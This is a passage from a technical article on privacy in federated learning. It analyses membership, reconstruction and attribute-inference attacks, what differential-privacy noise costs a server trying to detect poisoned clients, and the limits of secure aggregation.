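So the attack is weak even without noise, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is no better than guessing on two of the three benchmarks. The Digits figures at 1% FPR varied so much that the difference between 6.1% and 2.9% may be due to chance.

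Wang and colleagues also report a membership advantage that is still 0.27 on Office-Caltech at $\varepsilon = 1$, although the AUC is close to 0.5. The likely reason is that they chose the attacker's threshold by its score on the records they were testing. With few records, some threshold will usually score well by chance. The AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so it is more reliable here.

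### Why the attack did so poorly

These results might suggest that exact prototypes are fairly safe. But the distance score throws away most of the evidence. Writing $\mu$ for the mean of the class in the wider population, the squared distance is

$$\lVert x-p\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,(x-\mu)^\top(p-\mu) + \lVert p-\mu\rVert^2$$

The middle term measures how far the prototype is shifted towards the candidate, which is the evidence of membership. The last term is the same for every candidate. The first term measures how typical the candidate is of its class, and varies widely between images whether or not the client holds them. An attacker using the distance therefore tends to mistake typical non-members for members and to miss unusual members.

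The likelihood test from the previous section corrects for this. In a rough calculation for a class of 45 images with 50 useful directions, the distance score has an AUC of about 0.56 and the likelihood test about 0.77. If all 768 directions are useful, the distance score has an AUC of 0.73 and the likelihood test more than 0.99. A vetting server already has the estimates that the likelihood test needs.

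Class size matters too. The Digits clients trained on a tenth of their data, which for MNIST is about 600 images per class. In a class that large, a single image barely moves the mean. One of the Office-Caltech sources, however, has only 157 images in ten classes, so a client training on 30% of them would have about five per class. Such small classes may help explain why Office-Caltech has the highest AUC without noise.

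Averaging probably doesn't account for all of the leakage. With 600 images per class, the distance attack should have an AUC below 0.52 if the encoder has never seen the images. The Digits AUC of 0.609 is an average that includes a client with much smaller classes, but the adapters may also have contributed. They trained on the client's images for 20 rounds, which tends to pull those images towards their prototypes. The attack used the adapters, and the noise on the prototypes doesn't protect the adapters. A frozen encoder would remove this source of leakage.

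The experiment therefore gives little reason to trust that exact prototypes protect private data. There is more reason to trust noisy prototypes, because differential privacy also limits the attacks that Wang and colleagues didn't try.

### Matching a prototype is not the same as recovering an image

In the reconstruction attack, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image and changes its pixels, over as many as 10,000 steps, until its embedding matches the client's prototype. A small penalty keeps the image smooth. Without noise, the embedding of the finished image had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the prototype on all three benchmarks. (Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, and 1 is a perfect match.)

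This shows only that the optimisation found an image whose embedding matches the prototype, not that the image is a nearly perfect reconstruction of private data. A photograph contains far more numbers than the 512 in one of these embeddings, so a vast number of images share almost the same embedding, and many of them show nothing recognisable. The prototype is also an average, so there may be no private image with that embedding.

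Wang and colleagues evaluate the attack with measures based on embeddings. One is how often the finished image lies closest to the prototype of the right class, which was 100% of the time without noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it fell to 83% on Digits, 54% on PACS and 20% on Office-Caltech. But the attacker already knows the class, because each prototype arrives with its label. To show that the attack recovers private images, they would have to compare its pictures with the client's, using a measure such as LPIPS or SSIM.

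The same attack did recover some real information about the private data in a network intrusion detection system. In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) had ten organisations share their detection models and a prototype for each type of intrusion they had seen. A curious server then searched for a traffic record whose embedding matched a given prototype. The researchers compared this record with the average of the organisation's real records of that type.

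On X-IIoTID, a dataset of industrial devices, the attack's mean squared error was 74.10, compared with 1,112.75 for random guessing. On a dataset of 5G traffic, it was 66.89, compared with 1,380.42. The attack probably worked better here than it would on photographs because a traffic record has only dozens of features, which means that an embedding of 128 numbers has far fewer false matches.

Chennoufi and colleagues stress that the attack recovers a class average, not individual records. This is usually true, but the difference disappears when a class is very small, since the average of one record is the record itself. Their system is meant for this situation, because it helps organisations learn about attacks that only a few of them have seen. An average can also be sensitive in itself, for instance if it shows a competitor how intruders usually get into a company's network.

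They also added noise to the prototypes, which made the reconstructions worse with little effect on detection accuracy. The server still did much better than guessing. They added the noise without clipping, so it has no corresponding value of $\varepsilon$. They leave the system's robustness to poisoning for future work.

### Putting the noise where it does least harm

Adding the same noise to every coordinate is wasteful if only some coordinates help to tell classes apart. Wang and colleagues therefore have each client score its coordinates by comparing how much each one varies between classes with how much it varies within them. The client then adds less noise to the top-scoring fifth and more to the rest. Because this choice of coordinates depends on private data, the client randomizes it, using a tenth of its $\varepsilon$.

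Let $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ be the noise multiplier (noise divided by sensitivity) that would be needed if every coordinate were treated alike, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ the multipliers for the two groups. The privacy guarantee stays the same as long as

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_A}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_B}\right)^2 \le 1$$

Choosing the informative coordinates uses part of the privacy budget. With the rest, under the paper's settings, those coordinates get about 0.6 times as much noise as in the uniform scheme, and the others get about 1.7 times as much.

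They also change training so that the lengths of the embeddings are close to $R$. If $R$ is too large, every client has to add more noise than necessary, and if $R$ is too small, clipping destroys information.

| Benchmark, FedProto at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Uniform noise | Uneven noise only | Uneven noise and adjusted lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.36% | not reported | 96.05% |
| Office-Caltech | 90.82% | 93.06% | 93.36% |
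| PACS | 90.58% | 91.89% | 92.71% |

Average accuracy on these benchmarks rose in all six prototype systems tested, and the two privacy attacks worked about as well as before.

The uneven noise could help or hurt vetting. Flipped labels could be easier to detect, because they shift class means along the coordinates that separate the classes, which now have less noise. A faint scratch could be harder to detect, because it may mostly affect coordinates unrelated to the classes, which now have more noise. A client with a frozen encoder can't adjust the embedding lengths through training, but it could rescale every embedding to length $R$.

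### What the noise costs the server

None of these experiments included a server trying to detect poisoning, but we can calculate how well one would do because the size of the noise is known.

Suppose that $R = 1$, that embeddings have 768 numbers, and that poisoning moves a client's class mean by $s = 0.5$. This is a large shift, like rotating every embedding by about 29 degrees if they all have length 1. Without noise, the server would easily detect it, even with 45 images. The squared shift is 0.25, while chance differences between the images would put an honest client's mean at an average squared distance of at most $1/45$, or about 0.02, from the reference.

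Now add the noise for $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. The server doesn't know which way the poisoning has moved the mean, so it measures the squared distance between the noisy mean and the reference mean. For an honest client this is almost entirely noise. It averages $d\sigma^2 \approx 44$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d} \approx 2.2$. Poisoning adds 0.25 to the average. In units of the standard deviation, the signal is

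$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{0.25}{2.2} \approx 0.1$$

This is almost undetectable. With a threshold that fails 1% of honest clients, the server would catch about 1.4% of poisoned ones.

A server that knows the direction of the shift can do better by measuring only how far the mean has moved that way. The measurement then includes the noise of one coordinate instead of 768, and the signal is $s/\sigma = 0.5/0.24 \approx 2$. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the server would catch about 40% of poisoned clients. It can realistically know the direction for flipped labels, which move a class mean towards the other class's mean. For a backdoor, the server could add known triggers to its own images and measure how their embeddings move, but a new trigger might move them in a different direction.

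With 1,000 images in the class, the noise is 22 times smaller and the squared-distance signal rises from 0.1 to about 55, which the server can easily detect.

### Counting altered images

The reason for this difference is that the noise is designed to hide one record, while poisoning usually changes many. Suppose the attacker alters $k$ images and each embedding moves by $v$ in the same direction. The mean moves by $kv/n$. Since the noise is $10.8/n$ when $R = 1$, the signal for a server that knows the direction is

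$$\frac{kv/n}{10.8/n} = \frac{kv}{10.8}$$

The size of the class cancels out, so the signal depends on the number of images the attacker alters, not their share of the class. If each altered image moves by 0.5, the signal reaches three standard deviations at about 65 altered images. When the direction is unknown, the signal grows with the square of $k$, but it starts so low that reaching the same level takes about 230.

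An attacker with 1,000 images could therefore alter 45 of them and be as hard to detect as a small client that altered all of its images. The five poisoned clients in the FedEDAuth experiment had about 40 images each, or around 20 per class. Even if every embedding had moved by 0.5 in a direction the server knew, the signal in each class would have been only about 0.9, so the noise would probably have hidden all five clients.

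The classical formula adds more noise than necessary, and Balle and Wang show that an exact calculation removes at least a third of the noise variance. For the class of 45, this would raise the signal from 0.11 to at least 0.17 when the direction is unknown, and from 2.1 to at least 2.5 when it is known. Shorter embeddings also help. If the client first reduced its embeddings to 50 numbers and the whole shift survived, the squared-distance signal would be about 0.4. All of these are still weak signals for deciding whether to exclude a hospital.

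Balle and Wang also recommend denoising, in which the recipient shrinks a noisy result towards a plausible value. This can give a much better estimate of a client's mean, but it helps little with vetting because shrinking every client's deviation by the same factor leaves the clients' ranking unchanged.

### Honest differences and repeated rounds

The calculation so far treats honest clients as samples from one population. Real clients differ, and collecting more data does not remove those differences. Suppose the squared distances between honest clients' true means and the reference have a standard deviation of 0.03. In a class of 1,000, this variation is much larger than the noise, and the signal falls from 55 to about 8. In a class of 45, it makes almost no difference because the noise was already the main problem. For large clients, privacy noise is therefore a smaller obstacle to vetting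 than the ordinary differences in honest clients' data.

Every noisy mean a client sends reveals a little more about its data, and a server that receives 20 of them can average away much of the noise. To keep the same total $\varepsilon$ over 20 rounds, the client has to add about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, times as much noise each time. If the server vets the client on its first submission alone, the known-direction signal for the class of 45 drops from 2.1 to 0.5. For the class of 1,000, the squared-distance signal drops from 55 to less than 3, even if all honest clients are alike.

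If the encoder is frozen, a client's data gives the same mean every time, so the client needs vetting only once. It could send one noisy mean before training and use its whole privacy budget on that. But the server then couldn't request a fresh summary whenever the client looked suspicious. The client could resend the old noisy mean without losing more privacy, but this would give the server no new information.

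### Testing a client without seeing its mean

A noisy mean describes a client's class in 768 numbers, but the server only needs a yes or no. Statisticians have studied how to get that answer privately. In identity testing, a tester receives samples from an unknown distribution and decides whether it equals a given reference or differs from it by at least some distance $\alpha$.

Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Private Identity Testing for High-Dimensional Distributions*, study this for Gaussian data with known covariance. Without privacy, the tester needs on the order of $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ samples, where $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations of the data. Estimating the mean to the same accuracy takes about $d/\alpha^2$ samples. Testing needs fewer samples because the tester doesn't have to find the direction in which the mean has moved.

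Their practical private test needs roughly $\sqrt d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ extra samples for privacy. *Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing* (Narayanan, 2022) reduced this to $d^{1/4}/(\alpha\varepsilon)$. With $d = 768$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the formulas give about 110 samples for the test itself, plus 60 for privacy in the earlier version and 12 in the later one. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so these aren't real sample sizes, but they show that privacy need not account for most of the samples. Narayanan also shows that the same sample sizes suffice when the tester has to accept any distribution within $\alpha/2$ of the reference. Vetting needs this tolerance because an honest client never matches the reference exactly.

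In these results, the tester sees the raw data and only its verdict is private. A vetting server isn't allowed to see the raw data, so the client would have to run the test itself. To see how much this could gain, suppose the example client receives the reference mean, calculates the distance from its own clipped mean, and adds noise to that one number. Replacing an image changes the distance by at most $2R/n$. For one number, the client can use Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve and needs no $\delta$.

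| What the server receives, at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | Signal, 45 images | Signal, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy mean, direction unknown | 0.1 | 55 |
| Noisy mean, direction known | 2 | 46 |
| Noisy distance only, direction unknown | 7 | 160 |

(The signals are in standard deviations of the noise in each score. The first row overtakes the second at 1,000 images only because squaring exaggerates large shifts. Knowing the direction still gives the better test.)

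So a class of 45 images is large enough for private vetting if the client reveals only the distance. The signal is about 5, even after allowing for how far an honest client's mean would fall from the reference by chance. But a poisoner can report any distance, so the server needs a way to check the calculation.

### Clients that choose their own noise

Clients can lie about their means too, and noise makes some lies more powerful. Cheu, Smith and Ullman show why in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019), using a survey that asks each person one yes-or-no question. For privacy, everyone reports their true answer with 55% probability and the opposite otherwise. The reports are only weakly related to the truth, so the analyst has to multiply their average by 10 to estimate the real balance of opinion.

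That multiplication also magnifies dishonest reports. Suppose yes counts as +1 and no as −1, and 1% of the people, whose true answer is no, want to raise the result. If they pretend their answer is yes but randomise it as instructed, the estimate rises by 0.02. If they skip the randomisation and always report yes, it rises by 0.11.

Cheu and colleagues prove that every locally private protocol of this one-message kind has some such weakness. The attack gets stronger as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller and, for some tasks, as the number of possible answers grows. When the task is to estimate how often people use each of $d$ words, dishonest users can distort the result by about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ times as much as they could by only lying about their words. With 10,000 words and $\varepsilon = 1$, roughly 1% of the users could make the estimate worthless. Some popular protocols are much easier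 to manipulate than others that are equally accurate when everyone is honest.

The theorems assume that each user has a single record. A vetting client has many, and the noise hides any one of them but not all of them together, which is why the server could detect heavy poisoning in a class of 1,000. Clients with few records are closer to the single-record case. In a class of 45, the noise gives an honest submission a length of about 6.6, so a malicious client could send a vector of that length in any direction without its length looking unusual.

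If the server averaged the prototypes of 50 such clients, as FedProto does, this one submission could move the global prototype by about 0.13. A client that lied only about its images, but clipped and added noise as instructed, could move it by at most 0.04 on average. As with FedEDAuth, a malicious client could also pass vetting by describing clean images and training on others.

Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that users randomise as instructed, for example by having each device prove which software it is running. They also recommend cryptographic protocols that combine the users' data without showing it to the server. The noise can then go on the combined result, so each user has much less room to hide a false report. But the server can't work out from the combined result which clients to exclude, so vetting would need a protocol that checks each client's encrypted prototypes separately.

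## Inferring attributes and label mix from counts and moments

Noise can hide whether one image is in a class, but the server's operator may instead want to learn the diagnosis of a patient already known to have attended a hospital, or something about the hospital itself. Plain counts are sometimes enough to infer both. Means and covariances, which statisticians call moments, reveal more.

### Two totals that differ by one person

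Suppose a hospital reports that 45 of its 89 scans show a certain diagnosis, and a week later reports 46 of 90. If the server knows that only one patient joined in between, it can subtract the first report from the second and learn that she has the diagnosis, which neither report reveals on its own.

The same method works on exact means. The server can recover the new patient's embedding exactly by multiplying the new class mean by 46 and subtracting 45 times the old one. It can then look her up or apply the attribute classifiers that work on single embeddings. A client that adds a few records and then resubmits exact means effectively reveals the new embeddings.

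Subtraction can also work within a single release. The US Census Bureau publishes a table of Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents by race for each block (its smallest area), and another that covers only adults. Subtracting the second table from the first gives the counts for children. If a block has one Asian child, anyone can work out whether that child is Hispanic.

### DeSIA: inferring one attribute from about a hundred counts

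The useful differences are hard to find by hand when many tables overlap. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) automates the search and adds a statistical guess for people whose value the arithmetic doesn't determine.

The attacker knows everything about the target except one attribute. In the main experiment, it knows the person's block, sex, age and race, and tries to infer whether they are Hispanic. It also knows how many people are in the dataset and that nobody else in it shares the target's known characteristics, and it has records of similar people.

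The attack treats the number of people with each combination of characteristics as an unknown whole number. Every published count gives an equation. If a table shows seven Asian women, for example, the unknowns for Asian women of all ages, Hispanic or not, must add up to seven. Another equation requires that exactly one person match the target. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the equations. If the target is Hispanic in the solution it finds, the attack adds the constraint that the target is not Hispanic and runs the solver again. If there is no solution, the target must be Hispanic.

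Often another solution exists, so both answers remain possible. The attack then builds 20,000 artificial datasets, each containing the target and a random selection of the similar people, and sets whether each person is Hispanic by coin flip. It computes the published counts for each dataset and trains a simple classifier to predict the target's value from those counts. The classifier's prediction from the real counts is the attacker's guess.

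Mao and colleagues tested this on census records from ten large blocks. They used a tenth of each block (at least 454 people) as the private dataset and gave the attacker the rest. They released only one count for every four people. They replaced everyone's real value with a coin flip, because an attacker could otherwise have guessed it fairly well from race alone.

DeSIA had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier attack, which tries to rebuild the whole dataset and then looks up the target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, DeSIA's true positive rate was 14%. It was still 6% when the researchers left out everyone whose value the solver had proved, so the statistical step also exposes some people with high confidence.

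Adding noise to the counts weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Mao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ separately for each count, so the overall privacy guarantee is weaker than that value suggests. Someone who contributes to 20 of the counts may have a total $\varepsilon$ 20 times as large.

With a small change, the attack can also infer membership. The artificial datasets include the target only about half the time, and the classifier learns to identify which ones do. This version had an AUC of 0.85 and identified 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

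A client that sends only two class counts gives such an attack almost no information, but class means give it much more. For the example client, they contain 1,536 numbers about 89 images, or 17 per image, while the census attack had a quarter of a count per person. If the server knows that a patient's scan is in the dataset but not which of two diagnoses she has, it can check which class mean leans further towards her scan. By the same rough calculation as for membership, with 45 images per class and 50 useful directions, the server would be right about 77% of the time for a typical scan, even if the scan itself gave no hint of the diagnosis.

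### Class counts and business secrets

Class counts directly reveal a client's label mix. A hospital that submits counts by diagnosis discloses its case load, which could interest a competing hospital or an insurer negotiating prices.

The label mix can also be revealing when no single label is sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò et al., 2026) gives the example of cars that train a shared model to recognise traffic signs. The fact that a car has passed an animal warning sign is not sensitive, but the proportions of animal warnings, school crossings and other signs can suggest where the car usually drives, and even in which country.

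A client that leaves out its counts can still reveal them by sending a class covariance. The server can count the independent directions in which the embeddings vary and add one to get the number of examples in that class.

Noisy means can also reveal a class's count, because the noise shrinks as the class grows. At the privacy settings in the previous section, the length of a noisy mean varies randomly by less than 3%, so the server could estimate the size of a class of 45 to within about two.

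### Reading the label mix from a client's predictions

Even a client that submits no statistics may reveal its label mix once it starts training. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) demonstrates this in systems where clients share predictions instead of models. The server sends every client the same public images, and each client returns its model's predictions for them. The server combines the predictions, and the clients learn from the result.

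The attack exploits the fact that a model tends to favour the classes it saw most in training. Shi and colleagues trained a model on data with many cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of horses. On average it gave "horse" a probability of 0.57, but "cat" got 0.22 and "truck" 0.07, the highest of the wrong answers. The server can use this bias by choosing equal numbers of public images from each class and averaging the client's predicted probabilities:

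$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the list of probabilities that the client's model gives for public image $x_i$. If the model had no bias, every class would have about the same average probability. Classes with a higher average are probably more common in the client's data.

Shi and colleagues ran the attack on ten clients in each of three such systems. The attack outputs a full set of proportions, so they measured the error in those proportions instead of the percentage of correct guesses. The table shows the average error per class for one of the systems, DS-FL, on CIFAR-10.

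| Clients' label mixes | Attack | Random mix | Equal shares for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly balanced | 1 point | 5 points | about 2 points |
| Uneven | 3 points | 8 points | about 7 points |
| Very uneven | 3 points | 15 points | about 14 points |

The paper compares the attack only with randomly generated mixes. The last column shows the result of guessing equal shares, calculated from the distribution the researchers used to divide the data. This is a fairer comparison because an attacker who knew nothing would probably guess equal shares. The attack is only slightly better than that guess when clients are nearly balanced, but much better when they are very uneven. The very uneven clients also have the most distinctive mixes to hide.

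### Predicting the dominant class from guidance matrices

Yuca and colleagues found a similar leak in FedLEx, a system designed for clients with very different data. Before the main training starts, each FedLEx client trains the initial model briefly on its own data and records how much every parameter changes. It squares these changes and sends them to the server as a "guidance matrix". The server averages the matrices to work out how strongly to adjust each parameter later.

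To test what a matrix reveals, the researchers simulated 120 clients, each with 300 images of one to four kinds of traffic sign. They trained a random forest on some clients' matrices and used it to predict the most common kind of sign in the other clients' data. It was right between 50% and 84% of the time, depending on how the data was divided, compared with about 2% for guessing. It was more accurate for clients with fewer kinds of sign.

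Squaring removes the direction of every change, yet the sizes alone are surprisingly informative. The attacker needs labelled examples, but a vetting server could produce them by training simulated clients on its reference images. According to the abstract, the attack recovers clients' "label sets", but the experiment predicts only the most common label, which leaves three labels unknown for a client with four kinds of sign.

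Both experiments involve signals that clients send during training. If a hospital withholds its counts during vetting and then sends ordinary predictions or parameter changes, it may delay the disclosure by only a few minutes.

### What covariances add to means

Means and covariances differ in how well they help an attacker guess a hidden value. Suppose that patients at a clinic drink 10 units of alcohol a week on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who knows only the mean has to guess 10 for everybody. Now suppose the covariance shows a correlation of 0.6 between drinking and some blood test. For a patient whose result is two standard deviations above average, the best linear guess becomes

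$$10 + 0.6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16$$

The typical error also falls, from 5 units to 4. With more variables, the attacker can combine several such clues.

*Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this idea on statistics about football players. The attacker extracted rough correlations from a trained model, generated artificial players with the same correlations, and guessed the target's hidden attribute by averaging it over the artificial players who resembled the target. The guess fell in the right third of the range 49.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% without the extracted correlations and about 33% for random guessing. A client that submits its covariance gives the server exact values, so the server could probably do somewhat better.

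This kind of attack matters most when clients send statistics about named variables, such as age or blood pressure. It matters less for embeddings, because a server that has the target's image can compute the whole embedding and has no missing values to infer.

Covariances of embeddings mainly reveal more about what the dataset contains. Suppose a hospital's class mean lies halfway between the typical embeddings for two makes of scanner. The hospital might use both makes equally, or it might use a third make whose images fall in between. The covariance can distinguish these cases, because a mixture spreads the embeddings along the line between the two makes. If a share $q$ of the images comes from one make and the rest from the other, and their typical embeddings differ by a vector $\Delta$, the covariance gains a term $q(1-q)\Delta\Delta^\top$.

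#### Covariances hidden inside other submissions

A client may reveal its covariance without meaning to. Fassy El Fehri, Bellet and Bastien (2026), in *Differentially Private and Federated Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks*, describe an example from an earlier system for learning which variables directly influence which others. Each client in that system sends the server a matrix

$$B = (\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1}(\rho W - \beta + \Sigma)$$

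where $\Sigma$ is its covariance (strictly, the average product of each pair of variables). The server knows all the other quantities, so it can rearrange the equation:

$$\Sigma = \big(\rho(W - B) - \beta\big)(B - I)^{-1}$$

Fassy El Fehri and colleagues warn that covariances let attackers infer attributes, citing Creţu and colleagues, and reconstruct data, citing *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023). The reconstruction attack in that 2023 paper needs more than one covariance matrix.

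Huth and colleagues recovered the body mass index (BMI) values of 250 simulated patients to within about two trillionths. Their attacker is an analyst who can send new columns of numbers to the data owner and ask for the covariance between each one and the hidden BMI column. Each answer gives one equation about the 250 hidden values, so 250 well-chosen columns are enough to find them all. If the data owner adds noise, the attacker can repeat the process and average out the noise, unless the system limits the number of requests.

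A client submits only one summary during vetting, and the server usually can't recover individual embeddings from it because many different datasets have exactly the same mean and covariance. The closest a server could come to repeated queries would be to keep sending clients new encoders and asking for new summaries. Very small classes are an exception. If a class has two images, their embeddings lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the mean, and the covariance gives the direction and distance, so the server can recover both embeddings exactly.

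Membership is a more realistic concern for larger classes. *FPLIER* (2026), a system for analysing gene activity across several institutions, reveals only sums over all of them to its server. The paper still identifies a covariance-like matrix as the most dangerous of those sums. Its attack tests whether a record was in the data by measuring how much of the record lies outside the matrix's main directions of variation.

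Fassy El Fehri and colleagues note that the error from protecting a covariance with noise grows with the square of the number of variables, and an embedding of 768 numbers has a covariance with 295,296 distinct entries. Their method avoids most of this error by having each client choose and send only the few entries that matter most.

### The same information can predict how well training will go

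Servers have good reason to want to know what clients' datasets contain. *Task2Vec Readiness* (Mafuz and Silva, 2026), for example, tries to predict before training starts how well a group of clients will learn together. Each client passes up to 1,000 of its images through a fixed network with a small classifier on top, and measures how sensitive the predictions are to each part of the network. This produces a single list of 1,000 numbers that describes the whole dataset, and datasets that rely on the same visual features produce similar lists.

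The researchers then computed the average similarity of these lists across all pairs of clients, using four image collections and either 10 or 20 clients. In every case, groups with more similar lists ended up with better models, with correlations between 0.845 and 0.994.

Each correlation comes from only eight experiments, though, and for most of the collections those experiments differed mainly in how unevenly the researchers had divided the labels. A much simpler measure, how balanced each client's labels are on average, had correlations of 0.727 to 0.981. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, it did better than the similarity score (0.981 against 0.845). So when clients differ mainly in how their labels are divided, the server could make a good prediction from class counts alone.

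Mafuz and Silva suggest using the scores to choose clients but don't measure what the lists reveal. The scores predict performance because the lists reflect what each dataset contains. A hospital that wants to hide its case load would therefore have reason to object to the lists.

### Harm to a person and harm to an organisation

A server that learns a patient's diagnosis harms someone who may never have heard of federated learning, while one that learns the hospital's case load harms an organisation that chose to take part and could have negotiated a contract or refused. The harm to an organisation can still be serious. For example, a chip distributor could lose customers if they learned that half of its photographs showed counterfeits, even if nobody could identify a single chip.

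The two harms overlap when counts are small, since a count of one for a rare disease is also a fact about one patient. Facts about a group can also hurt its members. Creţu and colleagues imagine a depression-scoring model that reveals inner-city patients are more likely to have used illegal drugs. An employer could hold this against any depressed person from the inner city, including people whose records were never in the dataset.

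Differential privacy, in the usual form that protects single records, addresses only the first kind of harm. If two datasets differ in $k$ records instead of one, the guarantee weakens to

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Suppose the example client wants to look as if 9 of its 89 images were counterfeits instead of 45. The real and pretended datasets differ in 36 records, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the probabilities of the same output under each can differ by a factor of up to $e^{36}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$, which is no protection.

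The problem is easier to see with a single noisy count. Replacing one image changes the number of counterfeits by at most one, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the client can use Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. This makes it hard to tell whether any one chip was labelled as counterfeit, but the server can still estimate the overall share of counterfeits to within about 1.6 percentage points. To hide the difference between 9 and 45 counterfeits equally well, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 51, which would make the count useless.

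An experiment by Shi and colleagues seems to show the same thing. As they trained clients with more noise, the share of members that membership attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 15.76% to 1.29%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. The error in the inferred label mix, measured by KL divergence, rose only from 0.03 to 0.10, where 0 is perfect and a random mix scored 0.42.

However, these clients had nearly balanced labels. An attacker who guessed equal shares for every class would have scored about 0.05, so the attack under noise did worse than that guess. The noise also cut the models' accuracy from 59% to 21%, and even then $\varepsilon$ was 231.

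Creţu and colleagues provide better evidence from models trained with differential privacy. As they added more noise, their attack became less accurate at inferring correlations, but the models also became less accurate. The attack stopped beating a guess made without the model only when the models had become useless. This makes sense, because a model has to learn some of the overall patterns in its data to be useful.

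Vetting has the same problem, since noise that hid a change in 36 labels would also hide 36 flipped labels.

A hospital could also hide its case load by summarising the same number of scans, say 30, for every diagnosis. The server would then learn nothing about the mix from the class sizes. But if the hospital sent exact means, each chosen patient would be more exposed. In a class of 900 scans, using only 30 multiplies the leakage score of each chosen scan by 30, although this submission would no longer put the other 870 at risk.

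## Checking submissions the server cannot read

Cryptography can protect a client's submission without adding noise. In secure aggregation, clients mask their submissions so that the server recovers only the total over many clients. But vetting means examining each submission, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

Defences that work during training have the same problem. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) notes that secure aggregation preserves sums and averages but makes it infeasible to compute a median or a trimmed mean. The server can't tell which submission is the most extreme, so it can't discard it.

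### Masks that cancel

Suppose three distributors, A, B and C, want to tell the server how many counterfeits they hold in total, but not how many each one holds. They work modulo 100, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 37 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 64 for B and C. In each pair, one distributor adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

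| Distributor | Count | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 37 + 81 = 123 | 23 |
| B | 8 | 8 − 37 + 64 = 35 | 35 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 81 − 64 = −143 | 57 |

The server adds 23, 35 and 57 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the correct total. Each mask cancels because one distributor added it and another subtracted it. The server learns nothing about A's count from the 23 alone, since every possible count is equally likely to produce it.

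In practice, clients mask every number in a long vector, and each pair derives its masks from a key that the server can't compute. If C lost its connection before sending anything, its masks wouldn't cancel and the server's total of 58 would be meaningless. Practical protocols therefore have clients leave pieces of their keys with each other, so the remaining clients can remove the leftover masks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that this masking protects only confidentiality. It doesn't stop a client from submitting malformed or hostile numbers.

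### FedCGS: a classifier built from sums

Some systems can train a model without seeing any individual submission. In FedCGS, the system in *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning*, client $i$ computes three things:

$$A_i^j = \sum_{x \in D_i^j} f(x), \qquad B_i = \sum_{x \in D_i} f(x)^\top f(x), \qquad N_i^j = |D_i^j|$$

Here $D_i$ is the client's dataset, $D_i^j$ is the part of it in class $j$, and $f(x)$ is an image's embedding, written as a row. These are the same counts, sums of embeddings and sums of products as in the Gaussian-Head OFL family, except that $B_i$ covers all classes together. The server adds each of these over the clients to get $A^j$, $B$ and $N^j$. If $N$ is the total number of images and $\mu$ their overall mean embedding, then

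$$\mu^j = \frac{A^j}{N^j}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{B - N\mu^\top\mu}{N-1}$$

These class means and the shared covariance define a classifier with no further training. It assigns an image to the class whose mean is nearest, after correcting for the covariance and for how common each class is.

The totals don't depend on how the images are divided among clients, so FedCGS had the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63.95%, however unevenly the researchers divided them. FedPFT, which needs each client's mixtures separately, reached about 56%. But FedCGS isn't always the most accurate method that uses only one round of communication. On pictures of house numbers divided fairly evenly, it reached 57.77%, while Co-Boosting, which needs every client's model, reached 84.65%.

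By default, FedCGS uses secure aggregation only for the counts and sends $A_i^j$ and $B_i$ openly. The paper argues that private images are hard to recover from sums. In its test on a client with four pictures of aquarium fish, an attacker could rebuild a picture from its raw embedding but not from the sums.

However, the open sums largely reveal the hidden counts. A client's $A_i^j$ is roughly $N_i^j$ times the class mean $\mu^j$, which the server knows, so the server can estimate the count by dividing $A_i^j$ by $\mu^j$. If the client has no images in a class, its sum is exactly zero. A client that wants to hide its label mix needs the paper's other option, which applies secure aggregation to everything.

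### How a poisoned client disappears

Suppose 50 clients use that option, each with 45 images in a class and embeddings of length at most 1. One client's poisoned images move its class mean by 0.5. The shift would be easy to see in that client's own mean, because chance differences between images typically move a mean of 45 images by no more than 0.15. But the mean over all 50 clients moves by only 0.01, which is less than the roughly 0.02 that chance alone could move it.

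If five clients shifted their means in the same direction, the overall mean would move by 0.05 and the server might notice. It still couldn't tell which five were responsible, so it would have to accept or discard the total.

Masking also doesn't stop a client from sending absurd numbers. If distributor B reports 80 counterfeits instead of 8, the server gets a total of 87 and cannot trace the error.

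### EIFFeL: proving that a hidden submission passes a test

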